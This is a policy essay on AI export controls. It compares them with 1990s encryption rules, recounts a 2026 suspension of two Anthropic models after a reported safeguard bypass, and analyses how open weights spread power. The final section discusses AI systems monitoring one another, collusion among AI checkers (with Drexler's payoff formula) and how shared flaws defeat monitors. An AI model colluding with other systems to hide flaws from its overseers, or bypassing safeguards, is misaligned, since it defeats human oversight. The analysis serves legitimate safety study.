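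People still quote this ruling, but it is not a binding precedent. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in a two-sentence order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed the rules first, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but he lost in 2003 because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

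In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in Junger's case that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that precedent still stands. But the judges also said that national security can outweigh the right to speak, and they sent the case back for a lower court to consider the amended export rules. Neither case therefore left a binding appeals court ruling that the encryption controls were unconstitutional.

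### January 2000

Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most private customers after a single government review. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Some controls remained, including those on exports to embargoed countries.

Other governments were also loosening their controls. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) describes a gradual process in which the European Union removed controls between its members in 2000 and the Clinton administration then relaxed its rules for exports to those countries.

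The controls probably failed mainly because encryption was available abroad. A customer who could not buy an American product could download PGP or buy from a foreign company, so refusing a licence often cost an American firm a sale without keeping encryption from anyone. The Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) calls this availability the key reason for the failure. It also led to commercial pressure against the controls, which grew as online shopping made good encryption necessary for ordinary businesses.

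The lawsuits' contribution is harder to judge. The government rewrote its rules before the larger group of judges could hear Bernstein's case, which suggests that it feared losing, but it also had commercial reasons to act. Technical flaws weakened particular measures, such as Clipper's checksum and the 56-bit limit. Distrust of the government mattered most for escrow, which depended on people choosing to buy products that officials could unlock.

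For most of the decade, the controls did keep encryption weak in much of the American software that foreigners used, which presumably made interception easier for the NSA. The public cannot judge how valuable this was, because the agency does not publish what it learned.

### FREAK and Logjam

The weakened encryption outlasted the policy. The export rules had also limited the keys that computers use to set up a secure connection, often to 512 bits. These keys have to be much longer than the ones in the table because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility. Many websites and browsers kept supporting the 512-bit versions long after 2000 so they could still communicate with old software.

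In March 2015, researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could make them use an old export key, then break it in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing power. The NSA's website was among those vulnerable. Two months later, researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys, which affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites.

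Researchers demonstrated both attacks, rather than catching criminals using them. But the flaws put at risk people who were children when the controls ended, and Americans were no safer than the foreigners whose encryption the government had meant to weaken.

### The case for the analogy with AI

Writers were comparing AI with encryption before open-weight language models became a political issue. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed four similarities: both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of immaterial algorithms, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. It treated the encryption controls as a warning about poor regulation.

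More recent writers focus on how easily software can be copied. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says that open-weight models raise the old problem of controlling software that people can share at almost no cost. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) argues more generally that export controls on digital goods have fared far worse than controls on physical ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and concludes that governments should control hardware instead. It also warns that closing open models without other measures would push users towards systems that are harder to see and govern.

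This part of the analogy holds once a developer has published the weights. A model with three trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes. Someone with a fast connection of one gigabit per second could download it in about seven hours. Exporting it as a printed book would be impractical, since it would take three billion pages at 1,000 weights a page, but downloading makes that unnecessary.

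### Where the analogy breaks down

The comparison with encryption is much weaker for AI models that developers keep closed. One student wrote the encryption program Snuffle, and any competent programmer who understood the published mathematics could write something similar. But few organisations have the scarce chips and the money to train a leading AI model. The 2018 comparison relied on the assumption that developers use general-purpose hardware, which is no longer true for the most capable models.

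The Solicitors Journal gives two further differences between AI models and PGP. The developer of a closed model can cut customers off, but Zimmermann could not stop people who had a copy of PGP from using it. Leading models also usually need data-centre equipment to run, so even a thief with the weights would need large resources. The article adds that these defences are imperfect, because hostile states have those resources and open models usually catch up several months later.

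The most important difference between encryption and AI is what happens if control fails. A criminal can use strong encryption to hide a plan, but not to carry it out, and the same software protects everybody else's bank accounts and private messages. An AI model can help with the attack itself, by finding a way into a computer network or perhaps by guiding work on a pathogen. The outcome in the 1990s was tolerable largely because the software was defensive. The encryption controls may show that governments struggle to contain software, but they don't show that letting software spread is safe.

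The free speech cases may not protect open weights either. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. That makes weights more like object code, which the judges in Bernstein's case declined to rule on. Paradis (2024) disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, and would require the government to meet the most demanding test in free speech law. Rozenshtein's distinction is more persuasive for the weights themselves, since nobody can read them as an argument, but Paradis's view is more plausible for rules about what a model may write.

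### Lessons for AI

A government that wants to restrict a capability has to act before it is published. The PGP investigation began about two years after the program's release, when no verdict could have brought the copies back. Copies of a dangerous open-weight model couldn't be recalled after release either.

Fixed technical limits also go out of date, as the 56-bit limit did and as computing-power thresholds for AI training do. A regulator who replaces an old limit needs to make sure that other systems don't keep depending on it, as websites did with the 512-bit keys.

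The cryptographers' argument about key recovery applies to any system that gives an authority special access. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested AI chips that stop working unless they are regularly reauthorised. Anyone who stole the authorisation keys could switch off other people's computers, and a government that held them could do the same to its critics. These risks are a reason to divide control of the keys and to test the design in public, which the NSA did not do with Clipper.

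Spreading a protective technology also does not necessarily spread power. On the cr.yp.to blog (2024), Bernstein disputes a talk that called the liberalisation a win "at least in a narrow sense". The qualification is partly justified, because encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading what a customer sends to a large internet company, but the company can usually still read it.

Finally, a licensing scheme is easier to defend if it has specific criteria, firm deadlines and an appeal to a court. These safeguards, which the judges in Bernstein's case found missing, would limit officials' power even if weights turn out not to be speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, point out that administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment also constrain the licensing of AI models. But export law still covered software after the lawsuits. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the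 US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, considers the government's power to control intangible code settled since the 1990s. The Commerce Department used its export powers in June 2026 to order Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two models.

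## The 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it shut both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The case shows that a government can quickly stop a closed model it considers dangerous without having to explain much.

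### From release to return

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking.

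The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

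R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit, and that a cloud service has none. But the developer's control of the service is a chokepoint for a closed model. Anthropic could use it to shut out everybody, but could not shut out foreigners alone, because an email or internet address doesn't reveal a person's citizenship.

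On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all of them were American. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department withdrew the order for both models.

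In return, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them before being asked;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time, though the classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

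Mythos 5 remained restricted. The approved American organisations had regained access, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Officials therefore kept some say over who could use the model after dropping the licence requirement.

### Two accounts of the trigger

The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much that mattered.

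Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, draws the government's account from David Sacks. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. In his letter, Lutnick also cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he gave no details.

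Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the flaws minor and previously known. The company later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

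Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but its account is much more specific than the government's. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department bureau that issued the letter, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

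Anthropic has the better argument on marginal risk, because blocking Fable 5 keeps very little from a Chinese intelligence service if a Chinese model can do the same work. But officials may have worried more about the next bypass. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's hacking ability behind its safeguards, and Anthropic accepts that probably nobody can make a model completely resistant to bypasses. Still, no tester had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking tasks, and a narrow bypass is weak evidence that a broad one is close.

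### The legal basis

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It often uses published rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation.

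BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern specific customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The other lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the first an odd choice, because it concerns only certain countries and the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

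The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who gives controlled chip designs to a French colleague has exported them to France. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.

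The government's case is weakest on the meaning of "release". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they do not already cover it.

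In the government's favour, Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The department could also argue that access amounts to release because a rival can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the source code.

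Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if people need them to develop something like hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers more easily than blocking the whole model. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

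Weights fit the law better, since anyone who receives them has the technology itself, but a closed developer gives them only to certain employees. Published weights may fall outside the rules because the rules exempt software that is already widely available, though this exemption might not help a developer who received a letter before publishing. Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

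In practice, the government has the most control over developers who keep their models closed, because officials cannot shut off access to a model once its weights are published.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

On 23 June, the American company Legion LegalTech sued the government. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the order went beyond the department's legal powers and asked the court to cancel the order. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

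The suit therefore ended without settling whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption ended in much the same way. A government that withdraws a restriction can avoid an unfavourable precedent and still claim the same power later.

### A fast response and an unexplained one

For supporters of restriction, the order shows a practical advantage of closed models. Officials acted three days after the release, and the models were offline the same night. Such a shutdown would have been impossible with PGP, or with Fable 5 if Anthropic had published its weights.

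Officials also had some reason to be cautious, since Anthropic had argued that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

The shutdown also took the models away from defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Defenders in allied countries were still waiting for Mythos 5 after American organisations had it back.

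The way the order was issued gives people who fear concentrated power more to worry about. Kessler said that the order had no interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The government did not announce the order, and the public learned of it from Anthropic's announcement.

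Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the administration. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove retaliation, and OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved customers at the government's request. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government can show whether the company was singled out. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear even what changes had satisfied the department.

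The order may also make other developers more compliant. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies can voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't take part. That makes the scheme much less voluntary. AI developers now have the same reason to keep quiet as encryption exporters had in the 1990s.

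Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Foreign customers who agree have a new reason to prefer open-weight models, because American officials can't turn them off.

### Proposals for a statutory power

On 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. His proposal for independent audits also included "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein quotes it. Anthropic therefore objected to how the government used the power, and asked for a process set out in law that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

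Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to provide one, with meaningful standards and a defined procedure, if the federal government wants to switch AI models on and off. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties pointed out some of the gaps. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access and by what criteria. The judges in Bernstein's case had objected to similar gaps in the encryption rules.

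Mayer Brown describes a more modest option: BIS would publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer knew what concerned the government. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure. But the companies drafting the scale have a stake in low scores, so a regulator would need to check the scores independently.

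Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A slow procedure, for example, could leave a dangerous model online while officials gathered evidence, and testing before release would not remove that problem. The government had helped to test Fable 5, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, yet the bypass came to light within three days.

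A statute could keep the emergency power to suspend a model immediately, but have the suspension lapse after, say, two weeks unless officials gave their reasons to a court, in secret where necessary. The judge would still need independent technical advice on whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

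## Whether open weights disperse power

The customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 would have kept it if they had held the weights. How much power that would have given them is harder to say, because a person can have power over AI in at least four ways: by using a model, modifying it, training the next one or profiting from it. Open weights spread the first two kinds of power widely but do much less to spread the other two.

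### Using a model without permission

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model doesn't need the continued goodwill of the developer or the developer's government. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that relying on a single supplier lets one government switch off another country's AI overnight, while open weights let smaller laboratories, universities and states build without renting from a "foreign gatekeeper".

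For individuals, the main gain from open weights is privacy. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident who needs AI to plan the next day's protest. If she uses a closed service, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. An open-weight model running on her own laptop sends nothing to anyone. Closed services also usually require a bank card, which excludes billions of people.

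Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, overstates how secure it is to download a model and run it locally. He writes that no one can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face, but a government that filters the internet can block the site. A local model also gives no protection if the police seize the laptop or infect it with spyware. He also accepts that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal assistants that activists need.

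### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Stronger open models need far more than a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI publishes most of them at 4 bits each. The memory for the weights alone is therefore:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

The number format also stores a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts of the model use more bits.

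K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each piece of text it processes, but different pieces need different weights, so all the weights have to be in fast memory. A top consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes, and K3 would fill 49 of them. Eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, with 141 gigabytes each, are too few. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a setup that needed two servers of eight. A single server is enough with the newer B300 chip, which has 288 gigabytes.

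SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a B300 at $2.26 an hour for a large cloud company that owns it. The table applies that price to one server and to Moonshot AI's recommended minimum of 64 chips. The cheapest option comes from MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster*.

| Equipment | Total memory | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four Mac Studio computers | 2 terabytes | About $64,000 to buy |
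| 8 B300 chips | 2.3 terabytes | About $158,000 a year |
| 64 B300 chips | 18.4 terabytes | About $1.27 million a year |

The Mac version depends on compressing the weights to about 817 gigabytes, or 2.3 bits per weight, which usually makes a model less accurate. MindStudio adds that the exact configuration is reportedly no longer on sale. The yearly costs in the other two rows would be higher for anyone who has to rent the chips.

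A ministry, a bank or a large university could afford to run K3, but a small newspaper or a group of activists probably could not. Those groups could instead pay a hosting company for access. At Moonshot AI's launch prices of $3 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $15 per million output tokens, someone who sends a million tokens a day and receives 200,000 pays about $2,200 a year. The eight-chip server costs as much as 72 such users pay in total, so most people have good reason to rent access.

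Renting brings back some of the dependence, because the host can read a customer's questions and close the account. But the customer can move to another host and keep using the same model. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on one marketplace on the day the weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot AI, so competition between hosts had not yet lowered the price.

Even with open weights, countries depend on chipmakers. The setup guide for Moonshot AI's K3 in vLLM, a free program for running AI models, lists four chips known to run the model, three from Nvidia and one from AMD, both American companies. Other chips may work too, and the United States cannot easily take back chips that a country already owns. But the reauthorisation scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested for chips would let someone shut down an open model.

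### Modifying a model

The developer of a closed model decides what customers may change. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can train it further on their own documents, in their own language or for their own purposes. On the day Kimi K3 was released, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free tools for running the model and training it further.

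Many people modify open models. Alibaba claims that its Qwen models have more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face's count, which Constellation Research quotes, is about half that, at 151,448, and grows by roughly 200 a day. The developers have also become more varied. Industry's share of model development on Hugging Face fell from around 70 per cent before 2022 to about 37 per cent in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

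Few of these models are widely used. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6 per cent of the models on public repositories have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. These figures are weaker evidence of concentration than they seem, because 1.5 per cent of 2.96 million repositories is still about 44,000, and a model that a hospital adapts to its own records may need only one user. They do suggest that most people who modify models start from work by a small number of developers.

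Modifying the largest models is also expensive. A common method of retraining every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight. For K3, that is 45 terabytes, which takes more than 150 B300 chips to hold. Cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Even then, many would-be users lack suitable data as well as computing power, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out after the White House's 2023 executive order on AI.

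### Training the next model

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of its training, but not the data, chips or engineers that produced it. This is central to the best-known case against treating openness as a remedy for concentrated power, *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, Nature, 2024). The paper examines the models, data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power that people need to build and sell large AI systems.

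Widder and colleagues accept that open AI has benefits, such as letting outsiders inspect a model to some extent, reuse it and build on it. But they argue that these benefits do not change the industry's structure, because a handful of companies still have the chips, the data, the skilled staff and the means of reaching customers. Even the free software that developers use to build models came largely from companies such as Meta and Google, which gain when outsiders adopt their tools. They also argue that big companies use talk of openness to influence regulation in their favour.

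They conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power, and this still looks right for training. Someone who downloads K3 can use its answers to help train another model, but needs their own data centre to do this at scale. Terms of use may also forbid it. Databricks, for example, offers Kimi models to its business customers but bars them from using the models or their output to develop competing AI.

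Open research makes it easier for groups with money to build large models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of 688 billion weights built under the South Korean government's "Sovereign AI foundation model" project. Its designers chose the number of attention heads, the parts of the model that relate words to one another, partly based on results that Moonshot AI's Kimi team had published in 2025. South Korea gained a little independence because Moonshot AI shared its results, but it needed a national project to make use of them.

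Countries and companies without such a project depend on others continuing to publish weights. Nobody can withdraw the weights of K3, but Moonshot AI can keep its successor private. Chatham House notes that the French company Mistral began as an open laboratory in mid-2023 but by early 2024 had withheld the weights of its newest model, Mistral Large. A country that builds its public services on open models could therefore keep the models it has but fall behind if developers stop releasing new ones.

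### Who profits from free models

Companies often give models away because they sell something that people use alongside them. Suppose a customer pays $100 for some AI work, of which $70 goes to the developer of a closed model and $30 to the cloud company that runs it. If an equally good free model appears, the price can fall to $30. If customers then buy four times as much, the cloud company's sales rise to $120, while the closed model's developer loses its $70.

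That gives several large companies a reason to support open weights. Hindustan Times points out that Meta's open models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. Nvidia does better if many small builders everywhere need chips than if only a few laboratories do. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its own cloud platform, including to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa.

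Moonshot AI protects its income more directly. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Under K3's licence, any company that sells access to AI models and has revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot AI has kept much of its power to profit by restraining law-abiding competitors, but it has given up its power to prevent misuse, since a licence would do little to stop a criminal.

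A free model is just as useful to a school if its developer has a commercial motive, such as hoping to sell cloud services. But commercial motives make the supply of open models less secure, since a company that publishes weights to weaken a rival may stop once it is ahead.

### Who supplies the open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in summer 2025 and then widened their lead. By spring 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of a year's downloads, according to Hugging Face. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen in the six months to August, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far in 2026.

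Downloads are a poor measure of power, however. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a company may download it once and serve a million people. Counts also vary widely between sources. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) recorded 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Alibaba claims more than that for one family of models in six months, so either use has grown sharply or the two numbers measure different things.

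Three providers dominate American companies' paid use of models through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum article. Open models can be very popular with developers while most business customers still buy from a few companies.

The distribution of open weights is concentrated too. Longpre and colleagues describe Hugging Face as the main global platform for sharing them since 2019, and Gladstein writes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the company to acquire it. That acquisition would give the largest seller of AI chips control of the main site for open models. Users could switch sites more easily than they could replace Nvidia's chips, since anyone with a copy of a model can host it.

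### The same weights in a government's hands

A dissident and the secret police can download the same model, but the police have more data to use it on. They may hold phone records, camera footage and intercepted messages, along with the computers to process them. At K3's launch price, feeding in 10 million messages of 100 tokens each would cost about $3,000, not counting output. A smaller model could do much of the sorting for less. With open weights, no foreign company would see the messages or be able to refuse the work.

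The surveillance platform in Mali, which outlasted Anthropic's ban on its designer, is a real example of this. States such as China, which have their own leading AI companies, could build such systems anyway, so they gain less from foreign open weights than governments that could not train a capable model themselves. When those governments no longer depend on foreign suppliers, their citizens may lose an outside check on the government's power.

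The effect on private citizens depends partly on the country. In a democracy, courts and newspapers can use open models to examine the state, and the law limits what the state can do in return. Where those limits are missing, open weights may help a careful dissident avoid detection, but they may also help the police find many dissidents who are less careful.

### Checking the owners with an older model

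Open models trail the best closed ones by several months, but that may not matter for many kinds of scrutiny. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, its open model K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, against 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reporter tracing a company's hidden owners, or an auditor reading a million emails, needs a model good enough for the job, even if the company under investigation has a slightly better one.

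The lag matters much more in a direct contest, such as hacking or searching a stronger model for a hidden loyalty. It would matter more still if AI took over AI research and sped up progress.

Having the same weights wouldn't make the two sides equal either. A company with 100,000 B300 chips could run 12,500 copies of K3 on eight-chip servers, while a newspaper with one server could run one. More copies can search more code for flaws, test more ideas or write more propaganda. Publishing weights doesn't narrow this gap, but governments could narrow it by giving universities, courts and public-interest groups access to computing power.

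Open weights are most useful as a check when investigators would otherwise have to use a model supplied by the organisation they are investigating. A regulator with its own copy of an older open model and the servers to run it can continue an inquiry even if the developer cuts off its service. It still needs legal authority to obtain the company's records and to act on what it finds.

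## Many AI systems as checks on one another, and the case that they are unstable

A regulator can use an older open model to check a company's records, but people may be unable to follow what much more capable AI systems are doing. Some supporters of diffusion hope that AI systems controlled by different groups might then watch one another, as rival companies report each other's cheating and opposing lawyers look for flaws in each other's arguments. Critics expect many competing systems to race, fight, or cooperate against the people they are meant to serve.

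### Brin's reciprocal accountability

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, argued for rivalry among AI systems in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). He thinks only accountability has ever restrained powerful people, and that societies get it by making elites compete under rules in markets, courts, science, democracy and sport. He calls this reciprocal accountability. He expects that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems lying or cheating, so he wants people to reward them for exposing one another.

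Brin thinks AI systems would fail to check one another if a few companies or governments ran them all, if they spread as countless untraceable copies, or if they merged into a single system. He wants separate AI systems of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, and people and other AI systems could refuse to deal with any system without one. A system that exposed a rival's misdeeds would earn more memory or processing power.

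That does not support unrestricted open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can start an unregistered copy, which is close to the second outcome that Brin wants to avoid.

In the blog post *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin agreed with a reader who liked the idea but feared an AI arms race and thought the contest would need rules and referees. But he wants his method to work even after human regulators can no longer keep up, and he doesn't say who would judge the accusations. If AI systems did, they could acquit one another. People might still be able to judge them for a while, because checking a specific accusation is usually easier than discovering the offence. Brin admits at the end of his essay, "I don't know that it will work."

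### Drexler on avoiding collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler would rather not build AI systems with goals of their own. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task. One system might design a product, another test it and a third look for flaws. People could get very capable help this way without creating a single system that pursues broad goals.

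AI systems that check one another might still collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler adapts part of the 2019 report to ask what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested AI. He proposes using many systems with different abilities, knowledge and roles, and limiting how they communicate.

Suppose that ten systems inspect a design with a hidden flaw. Any system that reports the flaw earns a reward of 1, but if all ten keep quiet, each later gains B. A system that expects each of the other nine to keep quiet with probability q gains more from silence only if:

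q^9 × B > 1

B must be more than 512 times the reward for reporting if q is 0.5, but only about 2.6 times the reward if q is 0.9. Collusion is therefore much easier between systems that can predict one another. Copies of one model may not need to communicate to collude, since each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself.

Drexler returned to the subject in a 2022 essay, *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*, and argued against assuming that many highly capable systems would act as one. His critics reply that sufficiently intelligent systems would find ways to cooperate whatever people did to separate them. Nobody can yet test that claim on systems as capable as the ones they have in mind.

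### What extra checkers add

If each of k independent checkers misses a dangerous act with probability f, all of them miss it with probability f^k. But the checkers may also share a flaw, such as a gap in their training data. If that flaw defeats all of them with probability c, the chance that the act goes unnoticed is:

c + (1 − c)f^k

The table uses f = 0.2, so each checker misses one act in five even when the shared flaw plays no part.

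| Checkers (k) | All miss, no shared flaw (c = 0) | All miss, shared flaw (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

If the checkers share a flaw, the first two or three provide nearly all the benefit, and adding more cannot bring the risk below 5 per cent. Someone with five checkers would reduce the risk much more by halving the shared flaw than by adding five more checkers.

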